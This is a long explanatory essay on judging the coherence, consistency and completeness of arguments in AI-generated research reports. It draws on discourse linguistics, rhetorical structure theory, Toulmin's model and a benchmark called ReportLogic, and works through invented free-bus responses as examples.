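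Giora's explanation is that every part of a coherent text is about a single discourse topic. The topic must be a statement, because a name alone is too loose. In another of Giora's examples, someone says that Mary is very smart, and someone else replies that she has nice handwriting, lives with her uncle and dyes her hair. All of this is about Mary, but no single statement about her covers it. "Free buses" is also too loose a topic for a response, but "Free buses would not reduce traffic unless parking cost more" is specific enough to test each paragraph against. The reviewer can usually use the one-sentence answer they wrote for task alignment as the discourse topic.

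Giora (1997), in *Discourse coherence and theory of relevance*, sets three conditions for a well-formed informative text:

- Every part relates to the discourse topic, which the writer should preferably state at the start.
- Each part is at least as informative about that topic as the part before it.
- The writer marks any departure from these conditions, for example with "by the way".

Giora illustrates them with a passage that begins with the general claim that important scientific discoveries often happen by chance. It then describes a scientist who investigates one matter and finds a more important one, and gives penicillin as an example. If the passage continues with how Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, its topic changes. Twenty people judged that version more coherent when the Fleming sentence began a new paragraph.

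In an earlier experiment of Giora's, people read texts faster when the topic came at the beginning than at the end. This makes an early answer slightly preferable, although an argument that builds to its conclusion can be just as coherent. The informativeness condition suits short expository passages better than long reports. Applied strictly, it would count a closing summary as a fault.

According to Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, people attend to information that tells them a lot for little effort, and coherence follows from this, so it doesn't need a theory of its own. Giora's counterexample is a sentence that reports Bill's coming marriage to Susan and adds that "1976 was a great year for French wines". If a neighbor has just given the listeners a bottle from 1976, the remark is useful and easy to understand, but it still doesn't belong in the sentence. Wilson (1998),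 in *Discourse, coherence and relevance*, replied that relevance theory can account for intuitions about coherence. Giora, in *Discourse coherence is an independent notion*, maintained that a text can be relevant and incoherent. A rubric can use the example without settling the dispute. A paragraph that the user would be glad to have may do nothing for the answer, and such a paragraph should earn no credit under global coherence.

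A discourse topic only helps a reviewer decide whether a part of the text belongs. Rhetorical structure theory (RST) describes what each part does. It grew out of work in the 1980s on computer programs that write text, and Mann and Thompson (1988), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, gave it a new set of definitions. They describe a text mainly through the relations between its parts. Usually one part, the nucleus, is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. In the standard case, the nucleus is a claim and the satellite is evidence for it. Other satellites give background, concede a point or state a condition.

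The RST site's *Introduction to RST* describes a coherent text as one in which every part has an evident role and nothing seems to be missing, and says that RST deals with the roles. Each relation has a definition that the analyst must be able to defend. To label a passage as evidence, the analyst must find it plausible that readers might doubt the claim, that they will accept the passage, and that understanding it will make them believe the claim more. The site's example is the summary of a magazine article about Charles Darwin. People now tend to see Darwin as a biologist, but his main work on the voyage of the *Beagle* was geology. That work is evidence that he was a geologist, although the summary never uses the word "evidence".

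A reviewer can use an outline to find the parts of a response that serve no purpose. A full RST analysis would take far too long for a research report. Under the response's one-sentence answer, the reviewer writes a line for each section or paragraph stating what it does for that answer, such as "gives a reason", "answers an objection" or "limits the claim to large cities". "Discusses costs" is not enough because it names a subject rather than a role. If the reviewer cannot find a role for a section, or if the conclusion has no connection with the sections before it, the response loses coherence. Two reviewers may write different outlines without either being wrong, since RST itself allows more than one analysis of a text.

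The order of the points needs a separate check. Independent reasons can usually go in any order, and a response to a "why" question may properly consist of several such reasons. But if a response evaluates two options before describing them, the order does not suit the task.

It helps to write the outline with the headings covered, because headings can suggest a structure that the text lacks. To test automated judges, Zhao and colleagues added headings and signposts to reports without changing the underlying argument. They added the heading "A Complete Arc from Opening through Middlegame to Endgame" to a section on why the Go player Ke Jie won a game. The section's reasons are good judgment of complex positions, decisive sacrifices and flawless endgame play, and only the last of these belongs to a particular phase of the game. A reviewer who outlined the section from its heading would mistake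 this list of skills for a chronological account.

### Internal consistency

A text can be incoherent without contradicting itself. The RST site illustrates this with the Darwin summary, which would stop making sense as a text if it denied that Darwin's contribution to geology was evidence that he had worked as a geologist, even though no two of its statements would conflict. Internal consistency means the absence of such conflicts, and ReportLogic assesses it by whether numbers, definitions and positions stay compatible from beginning to end.

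Zhao and colleagues' main example is a report on the income and wealth of China's nine social strata. The query also asked about the size of the middle class, so the population shares are part of the answer. The report gives these figures:

| Stratum | Share of all households | Number of households |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (upper middle class) | 1% | 3.2 million |
| 3 (ordinary middle class) | 10% | 32 million |
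| 4 (*xiaokang*, or moderately well-off) | 45% | 144 million |
| 5 (subsistence) | "the lower half of 75%" | 80 million |
| 6–9 (basic survival) | about 25% | not given |

The figures for strata 2, 3 and 4 each imply a total of 320 million households, which makes the report look careful. Out of that total, the 80 million households in stratum 5 are 25%. The shares then add up to

1 + 10 + 45 + 25 + 25 = 106%

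and the report also assigns some households to stratum 1. Taking the odd phrase about stratum 5 literally makes matters worse. Half of 75% is 37.5%, or 120 million households, which conflicts with the stated 80 million and brings the total to 118.5%.

No single figure is implausible. Zhao and colleagues trace the conflict to the report, which doesn't explain whether the strata overlap or what the 75% is a share of. Their minimal repair is to state whether the strata are mutually exclusive, express every share as a percentage of all households, and check that the shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. This would make the figures checkable, but if the strata are exclusive, the shares will still add up to more than 100% and the writer will have to correct at least one.

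People often miss contradictions, even in short texts. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, people read brief paragraphs that contained contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradiction. When they later recalled the text, they often left out one or both statements or explained the conflict away. Warning readers does not solve the problem. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein told people to look for contradictions between neighboring sentences, and some who found none still rated their understanding as high. ReportLogic's English reports had to be at least 3,000 words long, so conflicting figures could be pages apart. Its reviewers agreed less about consistency than about any other dimension.

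Listing every figure, definition and recommendation that appears more than once, with its locations, is more dependable than reading attentively. The reviewer also adds up any shares that should total 100%. It may help to turn each entry into a question, such as "How much would free buses cost?", and answer it from each place in turn. *Text validation* offers some support for this. People who judged whether sentences were consistent with a text missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When asked explicit questions about the same content, people did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. They had apparently taken in the information but failed to compare it.

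The rubric also has to define what counts as a conflict. *TVIR* (2026) instructs an automated judge of research reports to count distinct contradictions and to ignore errors about the outside world, problems with citations, and changes of terminology unless they lead to a direct contradiction. ReportLogic is stricter about terms because it treats a shifting definition as a fault in itself.

One of Zhao and colleagues' deliberately damaged reports shows why consistency is difficult to judge. The original defines open banking as a framework under which banks must share customer data securely with other companies. The damaged version first gives a narrow sense, about access to accounts and data, then says people increasingly use the term for almost any financial service connected by software, including lending and insurance. A writer may legitimately distinguish two senses of a term, but the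 shift becomes a contradiction when the report establishes something about open banking in the narrow sense and later relies on it for the broad one. A report can also qualify a recommendation without contradicting it, as in "Yes, but phase it in", but a report that recommends free buses at the start and half-price fares at the end has changed its answer.

When both responses contain contradictions, the reviewer should consider how much of each answer would have to change to correct them, rather than only counting them. Two contradictions in a historical aside may matter less than one in a figure that the recommendation depends on.

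### Verdicts on the two bus responses

These are the notes that a reviewer might make:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | Yes, and phase the change in over two years | No, unless the city also raises parking charges |
| What the parts do | Answer and cost; traffic as a reason; fairness as a reason; funding and timetable | Loss of fare income (no role in the conclusion); effect on ridership; why traffic barely changes; what does influence drivers; answer |
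| Repeated figures and claims | Cost: $4 million, then half of $12 million | Few cars off the road: compatible with the claim that most new riders had walked |

A is slightly better on task alignment. Both responses prominently give a definite answer, and B's is conditional but not vague. But B treats the query as a question about traffic without stating that traffic is what matters. The user never mentioned a goal, and A also covers low-income residents.

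The two responses are closer on global coherence. Every part of A has a role, and its order of answer, reasons and timetable suits a recommendation. B has a tighter line of thought from its second sentence onward, but its opening point about fare income contributes nothing to the conclusion. A rater could reasonably prefer A slightly or call a tie. A's weak argument about traffic should not affect this verdict, because that section still serves as a reason, even if a bad one.

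B is clearly more consistent internally. Half of $12 million is $6 million, so A gives two costs for the same change, and the higher is 50% more than the lower. A doesn't mention that the city would save $2 million by no longer collecting fares, which could reconcile the two figures, and the reviewer should not supply that explanation. B's advantage comes partly from giving no figures. A vague response has fewer chances to contradict itself, so a rubric that rewards consistency also needs a criterion for how well each response supports its claims.

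## The order of information and the links between sentences

A response can answer the query, keep to one line of thought and never contradict itself, yet still be hard to follow from one sentence to the next. It may use a term before explaining it, or start a paragraph without showing how it relates to the previous one. ReportLogic covers these problems with two dimensions, concept introduction and local coherence. Both are based on an idea from linguistics about how people connect what they are reading with what they already know.

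### Given and new information

*Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977) describes an unspoken agreement between speakers and listeners. Most sentences combine given information, which the speaker believes the listener already knows, with new information, which the speaker believes the listener doesn't know. The speaker agrees to mark each kind correctly, and the listener relies on this. In "It was Percival who piqued the professor", the given information is that somebody piqued the professor, and the new information is that it was Percival. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what question the sentence would answer, which here is "Who piqued the professor?"

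The listener then understands the sentence in three steps:

1. Separate the given information from the new.
2. Search memory for the antecedent, meaning the thing that the given information refers to.
3. Attach the new information to the antecedent.

A listener who already knows that an unidentified person piqued the professor finds that person in memory at step 2 and adds the name at step 3. This also explains why sentences are usually easier when the given part comes first. The listener can start searching before the sentence ends, instead of holding the new part in mind with nothing to attach it to. *Conceptual combination and the given/new distinction* timed people as they decided whether sentences were true, and found that people started from the given words and related the new ones to them, which fits this account.

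Sometimes the listener has no direct antecedent in memory and has to infer one, which is called building a bridge. In "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too," the word "too" presupposes that somebody other than Bill is honest. Nobody has mentioned such a person, so the listener infers that the speaker thinks Democrats, and therefore John, are honest. The listener can infer this without agreeing with the speaker.

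In 1974, Haviland and Clark tested whether making a bridge takes readers time. They wrote 68 two-sentence sequences in pairs that had different first sentences but the same second sentence. "The beer was warm" came after either "Horace got some beer out of the car" or "Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car." Only the picnic version requires a bridge, from the supplies to the beer. Sixteen people read the sequences one sentence at a time and pressed a button when they felt they had understood each sentence. Each person saw a given second sentence only once.

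The picnic version took longer, but perhaps only because its first sentence lacked the word "beer." A repeat of the experiment therefore used "Horace was especially fond of beer," which contains the word but does not establish that any beer is present. Another experiment, with 27 people, used adverbs that refer to something earlier, such as "again." The sentence "This Christmas he got drunk again" followed either a sentence about Larry getting drunk last Christmas or one about him going to a lot of parties.

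| What the second sentence referred to | Reading time with a direct antecedent | Reading time with a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| A thing, such as the beer | 835 ms | 1,016 ms |
| A thing, with the noun in both first sentences | 1,031 ms | 1,168 ms |
| An earlier event, through words such as "again" | 1,323 ms | 1,397 ms |

The delays are real but short, about 0.07 to 0.2 seconds, and all the beer sequences were acceptable English. Clark and Haviland point out that speakers leave gaps all the time and conversation would be tedious if they didn't. A reviewer should therefore not count every gap the reader has to bridge as a fault.

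Two sentences are hard to follow when the reader cannot infer a link between them, or can infer several. An ordinary reader cannot connect "George Washington was the father of our country" to a next sentence that reads "It was Olivia who kissed Oscar." If a writer mentions Mavis's fondness for Marvin and then adds, "What he did was give her a diamond brooch," the gift may be the cause of her fondness or the result of it. In an argument, this kind of ambiguity can change what the writer is claiming.

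### Theme and rheme

The linguist Michael Halliday also divided sentences into theme and rheme. The University of Edinburgh's *Packaging information* explains that the theme is what the sentence is about and connects it to its context, while the rheme is what the writer says about the theme. The theme usually holds given information, but a writer can also begin with something new to the reader.

A common way to keep a text moving is to turn the rheme of one sentence into the theme of the next:

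> The city pays for its buses partly with fares. These fares bring in $6 million a year. That sum would have to come from taxes if the buses were free.

The opening sentence ends with fares, and the next begins with them. That sentence ends with a sum of money, which then begins the last one. The same facts are harder to follow if the later sentences begin with what is new:

> The city pays for its buses partly with fares. About $6 million a year comes from these fares. Taxes would have to provide that sum if the buses were free.

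The reader now reads about the $6 million, and later the taxes, before learning how either relates to the discussion. This hardly matters in three short sentences, but it can matter in a long paragraph full of unfamiliar terms.

A reviewer should not require every sentence to refer to something in the sentence before it. Rossen-Knill's *Refining the Given-New Expectation for Classroom Use* describes a teacher whose students had learned to look for such a link in each sentence. They then read a published paragraph about the stigma of AIDS. Its third sentence lists what people with AIDS have suffered, and its fourth begins with fear of stigma, which refers back to the second sentence rather than the third. The paragraph reads well because the reader still has stigma in mind.

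The benefit of putting given information first also depends on the kind of sentence. The University of Edinburgh page describes an experiment in which Brown, Savova and Gibson compared how fast people read two sentence forms. In the form "showed the violinist a notebook", people read faster when the given item came first. In the form "showed the notebook to a violinist", the order made little difference, and people read slightly faster, if anything, when the new item came first.

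### Cohesion and coherence

Cohesion consists of the visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated words, and connectives like "however" and "therefore". Coherence is the connection in meaning. According to Kintsch and Rawson, markers of cohesion often signal how ideas are related, but not always, and readers infer the rest. This invented passage has plenty of cohesion:

> Free buses are popular with passengers. However, many passengers also own bicycles. Bicycles, therefore, need safe places to park. Moreover, safe parking is expensive in city centers. Consequently, rents there have risen for years.

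The passage shows that good order alone doesn't make an argument. Every sentence after the first has a connective and takes up something from the sentence before, and the information moves from given to new. But owning a bicycle doesn't contrast with liking free buses, and the cost of bicycle parking is not why rents have risen.

The opposite is also possible:

> The last bus leaves at nine. Night-shift nurses drive to work.

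These sentences have no connective and no repeated word, yet most readers will understand that the nurses drive because the buses stop too early.

Connectives are still useful when they are accurate. *Generating Causal Relations in Scientific Texts* describes them as explicit instructions for organizing what a text contains, and cites many studies in which they improved comprehension or memory. Without a connective, readers might take the nurses' driving as the reason the buses stop at nine. So a reviewer should check connectives rather than ignore them. One way is to cover the connective, work out how the two sentences are related, and then see whether the connective fits. A connective deserves no credit if the reviewer can find no relation between the sentences.

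### The Princeton case

The clearest example of cohesion without coherence in ReportLogic is an answer to someone who asked how to think about leaving a job for a fully funded PhD at Princeton. Zhao and colleagues quote two adjacent paragraphs from it in translation.

One paragraph covers the risks that remain even with full funding: the person must plan for living costs and international travel, and will lose an income by resigning. It concludes that the person should assess their finances and make a detailed budget. The next paragraph begins "From a career development perspective" and states that the value of the move depends on the person's goals and industry. It then lists benefits: good training, academic networks, and a reputation that can bring more job offers and higher starting salaries.

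The response is easy to read. Each paragraph is relevant to the query, and the phrase at the start of the second announces the change of subject. But the rest of the response doesn't build on the risks, so a reader could skip that paragraph and understand the one on benefits equally well. The response never states how much financial pressure would be too much, or whether higher pay later would make up for lost income now.

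In given-new terms, the career paragraph refers back to the query, which already mentioned resigning and Princeton, but not to the conclusion about finances. This helps to explain why the text feels smooth, since the reader always knows what the topic is. Zhao and colleagues call the result "smooth but checklist-like" and suggest a small repair. The writer should add a sentence that turns the risks into a condition, such as a level of savings and a tolerance for stress, and then begin the next paragraph by stating that the long-term benefits prevail only if the condition holds. An invented version might run:

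> The financial risk is acceptable if your savings would cover six months of unexpected costs. If they would, the long-term benefits for your career are likely to matter more than the lost income.

The repaired text uses the result of one paragraph as the starting point of the next. It still needs a reason for the six months and for the claim that the benefits matter more, but that concerns whether the argument is complete.

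This criticism does not apply to every list. If the query had been "What are the pros and cons of a Princeton PhD?", the response could have listed risks and benefits without weighing them against each other. But this person was facing a decision, so the response had to weigh them somewhere. If a later section had done so, the break between the two paragraphs would have been a minor fault. A reviewer who finds such a break should therefore read on before deciding how much it matters.

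### Two dimensions

ReportLogic asks reviewers to compare how two responses introduce concepts, starting with the opening. Reviewers check whether each response gives the necessary background, context or motivation before its main claim. An opening is weak if it jumps straight into abstract discussion or uses undefined terms. If both openings are reasonable, reviewers compare how the body of each response introduces new concepts, models and terms, and whether it explains them briefly.

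In one of the reports that Zhao and colleagues damaged on purpose, the background comes too late for a reader who doesn't know the terms in the opening. The original begins by explaining that technology, regulation and consumers' expectations are transforming the financial industry, and gives the background, including the financial crisis of 2008. The damaged version opens with the claim that "RegTech, tokenization, and embedded finance" are redefining the sector, and moves the background to a later paragraph.

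For local coherence, reviewers judge which response moves more reasonably from one sentence or paragraph to the next, without breaks or leaps. The Princeton answer fails on this criterion, though its opening might be good.

With instance-specific items, reviewers agreed less about local coherence (Fleiss' kappa 0.68) than about concept introduction (0.76). Of the eight dimensions, only internal consistency had a lower kappa. A reviewer can point to an undefined term, but faults in local coherence rarely amount to one clearly wrong sentence, as Zhao and colleagues note in discussing their automated judge. A condition changes slightly or a claim becomes broader, and the reader notices only by comparing several sentences. Damage of this kind misled the judge more easily, and it had the same effect on OpenAI's o3, perhaps because o3 supplied the missing links itself.

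People can also overlook a claim because of where it stands in a sentence. Hornby (1974), whose experiment Clark and Haviland describe, read people a sentence, showed them a picture for a twentieth of a second, and asked whether the sentence was true of the picture. If the picture showed a girl petting a cat, "It is the boy who is petting the cat" would have an error in the new information, and "It is the girl who is petting the dog" would have one in the given information. People missed 39% of errors in the new information and 72% of those in the given information. Ferreira and Lowder (2016) propose, as a general explanation, that people process given information only well enough to get by and concentrate on what is new.

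A reviewer has far longer than a twentieth of a second, so the percentages won't carry over to reports, though the risk probably will. "Free buses would reduce traffic" is an open claim, and a reader may ask why. "The traffic that free buses would remove costs the city millions" treats the same claim as settled. *‘Actually given’ versus ‘presented as given’* (2021) draws the relevant distinction in its title. ReportLogic's concept-introduction dimension covers assumptions as well as terms, so reviewers should check whether the response has established what it treats as given.

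### Given for whom?

In another of Clark and Haviland's examples, a sentence about a full moon in the middle of March comes before "This time it was Maxine that Max killed." The two sentences seem unconnected to a reader who doesn't know that Max is a werewolf. Two reviewers with different knowledge could therefore disagree about whether a passage is coherent, and both could be right about their own reading.

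Readers can lose track of a term they have already met. Rossen-Knill imagines a paper that mentions utilitarianism on its first page and not again until page nine, where a sentence begins "Utilitarianism accounts for the character's decision." The writer treats the term as given, but the reader has stopped thinking about it and is surprised. A phrase like "as noted earlier" would remind the reader. Long research reports are particularly prone to this problem, and a reviewer who searches for the definition and finds it on page one may miss it.

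The reader's knowledge can reverse which text works better. *Are Good Texts Always Better* (McNamara et al., 1996) reports two experiments on how students learn from science texts. In one, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, then recalled what they could, answered written questions and sorted key words into groups. Students did better with the versions that were more globally coherent and explained more.

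The other experiment used four versions of a text, combining high or low local coherence with high or low global coherence. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from a coherent text, while those who knew a lot learned more from the least coherent one. The knowledgeable students' gains appeared mainly in tasks that required understanding, such as drawing inferences, solving problems and sorting key words, rather than in remembering the text. The researchers attributed this to the gaps in the text, which forced these students to work out the missing relations themselves. *Beyond the Distributed Practice Effect* notes that several studies by McNamara's group found the same reversal.

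The effort of filling gaps helped the students because they were reading to learn, but that isn't a reason for a rubric for experts to reward gaps. Someone who reads a report to make a decision needs to know the writer's reasoning, and an expert may fill a gap with a better argument than the writer had. The response that states the missing step should win on that point, unless the step is obvious to the intended reader, in which case a tie is fair.

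The finding is more worrying when applied to reviewers, because people with a lot of background knowledge may fill gaps without noticing and then report that the text was coherent. ReportLogic's reviewers all had at least a master's degree in a field such as linguistics, philosophy or technical writing. As for beginners, McNamara and two coauthors concluded from a study of young readers that adding cohesion cues without explanatory information was unlikely to be enough to help with a difficult text.

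ReportLogic's definitions refer to "readers" without specifying what these readers know. A rubric can fix this by describing a specific reader, for example "a city councillor who uses the local buses but has no training in transport". Each reviewer then marks any term the councillor wouldn't know and any link between sentences that the councillor couldn't supply. Specifying the reader also limits how much a response should explain. The given-new contract requires new information to be new to the listener, so a paragraph telling the councillor what a bus fare is would also break it.

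### Background or answer first

Even when a rubric specifies the reader, there can be conflicting reasons for what to put first. The linguist Jeanette Gundel proposed two conflicting principles: start with what matters most, and mention what is given before adding anything new about it. In *Competing motivations in ordering ‘new’ and ‘old’ information*, Narasimhan, Dimroth and colleagues describe experiments in which people named pairs of objects, one of which they had just seen and named. German-speaking adults overwhelmingly named the old object first, while children aged three to five tended to start with the new one. English-speaking adults also preferred to start with the old object, but in preliminary results this preference was weaker when they had to remember something else at the same time. Naming pairs of objects is very different from writing a report, but the results suggest that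 both orders have some appeal.

The same conflict exists inside ReportLogic. Task alignment favors a clear answer at the beginning or the end, while concept introduction favors background before the main claim. A response that begins with "Yes" could win on task alignment and lose on concept introduction because of that opening.

Much of the conflict disappears if the reviewer counts the query as part of the text. Clark and Haviland explain that a question and its direct answer share their given information. Someone who asks whether the city should make its buses free already has the city, the buses and the proposal in mind. The answer "Yes, the city should make its buses free" adds only the "yes", so it follows the given-new order without any preamble.

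Background has to come early only if the answer contains something the query did not supply, and then a clause is often enough. "The city should introduce fare capping instead" would puzzle the councillor. "The city should instead limit what a passenger pays in a day, which is known as fare capping" would not. An item could settle the matter in advance:

> Which response better prepares a city councillor with no training in transport for its main claim? A response that opens with its answer prepares the councillor well if it takes the answer's terms from the query or explains them in that sentence. Background before the answer counts in a response's favor only if the councillor needs it to understand the answer. If both openings are equally good, the rater compares how the responses introduce new terms later.

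This wording favors early answers without requiring them. If readers need two sentences on how the city funds its buses to understand the recommendation, a response can put those sentences first without being rated lower.

### The two bus responses compared

For the councillor, response A introduces concepts better than response B. A opens with its answer, using only concepts from the query, and nothing later in the response needs a definition. B opens with the term "farebox recovery" without explaining that it means the share of running costs that fares cover. The councillor might guess the meaning from the remark that free buses would reduce it to zero, but could just as well take it for the total income from fares. At that point B has not indicated its answer, so the reader cannot tell why the term matters, and B never uses the term again. A transport planner would not need the term explained,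 so A's advantage would be only slight for that reader.

B is better on local coherence. The two responses have about the same number of connectives, so counting them would not show which is more coherent. From its second sentence on, each step in B builds on the one before: ridership would grow, the new riders had mostly walked, few cars therefore left the road, and drivers care more about the price of parking. That last step leads to the recommendation. The only awkward transition is from farebox recovery to ridership.

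A's sections on traffic and fairness give independent reasons, so "Moreover" links them accurately. Its funding section is weaker. It starts from the bus system's whole budget instead of the cost stated at the beginning, and the reader has to work out how the two are related. "Consequently" then introduces a two-year timetable, and the reader has to infer that the city could not find the money all at once.

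The "Therefore" in A's traffic section makes it clear to the councillor that A is inferring less traffic from higher ridership, but A doesn't explain why one would lead to the other. ReportLogic's wording would let reviewers penalize this twice, as a leap under local coherence and as a gap in the reasoning. A rubric should count it only once, and the gap in the reasoning is the more natural place. B still wins on local coherence without this fault, though by less.

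## Whether the argument is complete

To judge how serious the missing step in response A's traffic argument is, a reviewer needs to know which parts an argument can have and which a writer may leave out.

### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin sorted the parts of an everyday argument by the job each part does. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a scheme for auditing the decisions of AI agents, repeats Toulmin's own example about a man called Harry:

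| Part | Its job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the arguer wants others to accept | Harry is a British subject |
| Grounds | Give the facts behind the claim | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant | Explains why those facts support the claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The relevant laws |
| Qualifier | Shows how strong the claim is | "Presumably" |
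| Rebuttal | Gives the conditions under which the claim would fail | Unless both of his parents were aliens |

Naming the parts of an argument helps people find out what they disagree about. Someone who doubts the grounds can check Harry's birth certificate, but checking the warrant requires a law book. *GroundWork* (2026) applies the model to a city's debate about protected bike lanes. A resident may accept all the evidence and still doubt the warrant, which is that safer infrastructure reduces cyclists' risk of a crash. Another may accept the argument in general but add an exception.

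According to *TRACE*, most arguments state the claim and the grounds but leave out the warrant and the exceptions, and they exaggerate the strength of the claim.

### Three tests of the premises

Toulmin's model shows whether an argument is missing a part, but not whether its parts are sound. "Harry was born in Bermuda" serves as grounds even if it is false. Informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, therefore tests premises for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, the three parts of cogency. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had language models use the same tests to compare arguments.

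Suppose someone argues that free buses would reduce traffic. The premise "Every driver in the city would switch to the bus" is not acceptable, because nobody has reason to believe it. "The buses are blue" is acceptable but irrelevant. "My neighbor has promised to stop driving" is acceptable and relevant but not sufficient, because it concerns only one driver.

The tests catch an argument that has all six parts of Toulmin's model but rests on a falsehood. They are less helpful in locating a gap. A reviewer who finds the premises insufficient may have noticed too few facts, a missing warrant, or a claim stronger than the facts allow. Toulmin's model separates these faults. The writer would fix the first with more research, the second with a sentence of explanation, and the third by adding "probably".

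### ReportLogic's three dimensions

The three dimensions in ReportLogic's structural layer correspond to Toulmin's parts as follows:

| Dimension | Toulmin's parts | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Grounds | A main claim has no data, studies or cases behind it |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | Warrant | The response jumps from a fact to its supposed effect |
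| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Qualifier, rebuttal | The response presents a forecast as certain |

The rubric covers the claim under task alignment, in the macro layer. It has no separate dimension for backing, so a reviewer who doubts a stated warrant has to record the doubt under warrants. It also largely omits acceptability, because Zhao and colleagues leave out factual correctness. A report could therefore be judged better on evidence even if a language model made up its figures.

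The evidence and warrant dimensions also overlap. Zhao and colleagues define good evidence partly by whether its relation to the conclusion is clear, and in their carbon-tax item they ask which response explains how the evidence justifies the conclusion. That explanation is the warrant, so a response that leaves it out could lose on both dimensions for one fault. A rubric can prevent this by limiting the evidence item to what the response offers as support and assessing its link to the conclusion under the warrant item.

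### The cell-lysis report

The main example of a missing warrant in ReportLogic is a report on the market for cell lysis devices, laboratory machines that break cells open so that researchers can get at the DNA or proteins inside. The report attributes the market's growth to progress in the life sciences, the expansion of the biomedical industry, new technology such as automation, and government policy.

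For the biomedical industry, the report gives grounds (the industry is expanding, especially in biopharmaceuticals and molecular diagnostics) and a claim (this has driven demand for the devices). It gives no mechanism that connects them. Zhao and colleagues sketch the missing chain, which might read like this when written out:

1. As the industry grows, diagnostic laboratories and drug companies process more samples.
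2. They have to break open the cells in a sample before they can analyze the contents, so they carry out more lysis.
3. Their existing devices cannot keep up, and lysis begins to delay the rest of the work.
4. They buy more devices, or replace their old ones with faster models.

Any of these steps could be false. Laboratories may have idle machines, or they may break the cells open with chemicals instead. An investor who read the chain would know to ask about both possibilities. The original sentence hides them by going straight from growth to demand.

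The chain still needs evidence, such as figures on how many samples laboratories process or how long the samples wait. Adding the chain alone would improve the report's warrants, but the report could still lose on evidence.

The missing mechanism matters even more for new technology, because it could reverse the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that technology might lower costs, speed up the work or create new uses for the devices. New uses would probably increase sales, but if one faster machine can do the work of two old ones, laboratories may need fewer.

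The passage on policy has a similar gap. The report claims that policy creates a favorable environment, but it mentions no policy that would lead a laboratory to buy a device, such as a research grant that pays for equipment. These gaps are easy to miss because all the causes are plausible and the report sounds like a professional market analysis.

### How much an argument may leave out

Even the repaired chain leaves out the assumptions that laboratories dislike delays and that they can afford new machines. Toulmin expected such omissions. He wrote, "Data are appealed to explicitly, warrants implicitly" (quoted in Habernal and Gurevych, 2016, *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*).

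Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that nobody can state everything an argument relies on. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are therefore equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant a third premise: if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this but still does not accept the conclusion, because nobody has stated that the three premises together lead to it. Achilles adds that as a fourth premise, but the same objection applies again, however many premises he adds.

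A rubric that required a response to state every rule of inference it uses would make the Tortoise's demand, and no response could satisfy it. "Complete" has to mean something weaker. The argument for a workable definition runs as follows:

1. No argument can state everything that its conclusion depends on.
2. A complete argument may therefore leave something out.
3. It may not leave out just anything, because some extra premise would complete any argument, however bad.
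4. An omission is harmless if the intended reader can tell which premise is missing and already has reason to accept it.
5. An argument is therefore complete for a particular reader if that reader can supply what is missing without guessing.

"The last bus leaves at nine, so nurses who finish at midnight drive to work" is complete for nearly everyone, because readers can add for themselves that these nurses need a way home. A city councillor reading A's traffic argument can work out that it depends on the new bus riders being people who used to drive, but would have to guess whether they were.

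One correct objection is that Carroll's story is about rules of inference, while "the new riders used to drive" is a claim about the world. A rubric could require a response to state all such claims without starting the Tortoise's regress. Carroll shows that explanation has to stop somewhere, but not that it may stop before the claim about the riders. The argument's first premise is still true in practice, because the list of claims about the world has no natural end either. A traffic forecast also assumes that the buses will keep running and that the city's roads will stay open. The reader's knowledge, as described in the fourth step, therefore has to determine where a response can stop.

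Under this definition, an argument can be complete even if it relies on a false premise, because readers can have reason to accept something false. For example, a councillor who had read that free buses mostly attract drivers would find A's traffic argument complete. This is another objection to the definition, but the premise is false rather than missing, and the test of acceptability covers false premises. A rubric can reduce the problem by assuming that the imagined reader has only common knowledge.

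Reviewers may also disagree about what a councillor knows, and no definition will prevent that. But a disagreement about one identifiable premise is easier to settle than one about whether a response "feels complete".

Finding a missing premise can be hard. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues had two experts judge warrants that linked reasons to claims. An acceptable warrant had to explain the link fully, be necessary for the inference, and not be trivial. "If the biomedical industry grows, demand for lysis devices grows" would be trivial, since it only repeats the step it should explain. The experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants that GPT-4 wrote and 45.5% of those that people wrote. Readers may follow an argument without being able to put its warrant into words, so these figures probably understate what they can supply. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't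 assume that a missing warrant is obvious.

### Finding the parts in a real text

Toulmin's parts are harder to tell apart in ordinary prose than in the example about Harry. According to Response B, most of the new riders in other cities used to walk. This is grounds for the claim that few cars left the road. It also explains why higher ridership need not mean less traffic, so it looks like part of a warrant too. As *TRACE* observes, the boundary between grounds and warrant depends on who does the analysis.

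Habernal and Gurevych measured how well people can find such parts. They first tried Toulmin's model on 40 online comments and forum posts about education topics such as homeschooling and prayer in schools. The writers almost never stated a warrant and never said how certain they were, so the researchers dropped warrants and qualifiers from the model. They renamed grounds "premises", added refutations, which are answers to rebuttals, and redefined backing as extra support for the whole argument, such as a personal experience.

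Three annotators then marked the parts in a larger collection of texts. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that takes into account both the label and where each marked passage begins and ends:

| Part | Comments and forum posts | Articles and blog posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Premise | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Backing | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| Rebuttal | 0.37 | 0.01 |
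| Refutation | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| All parts together | 0.60 | 0.09 |

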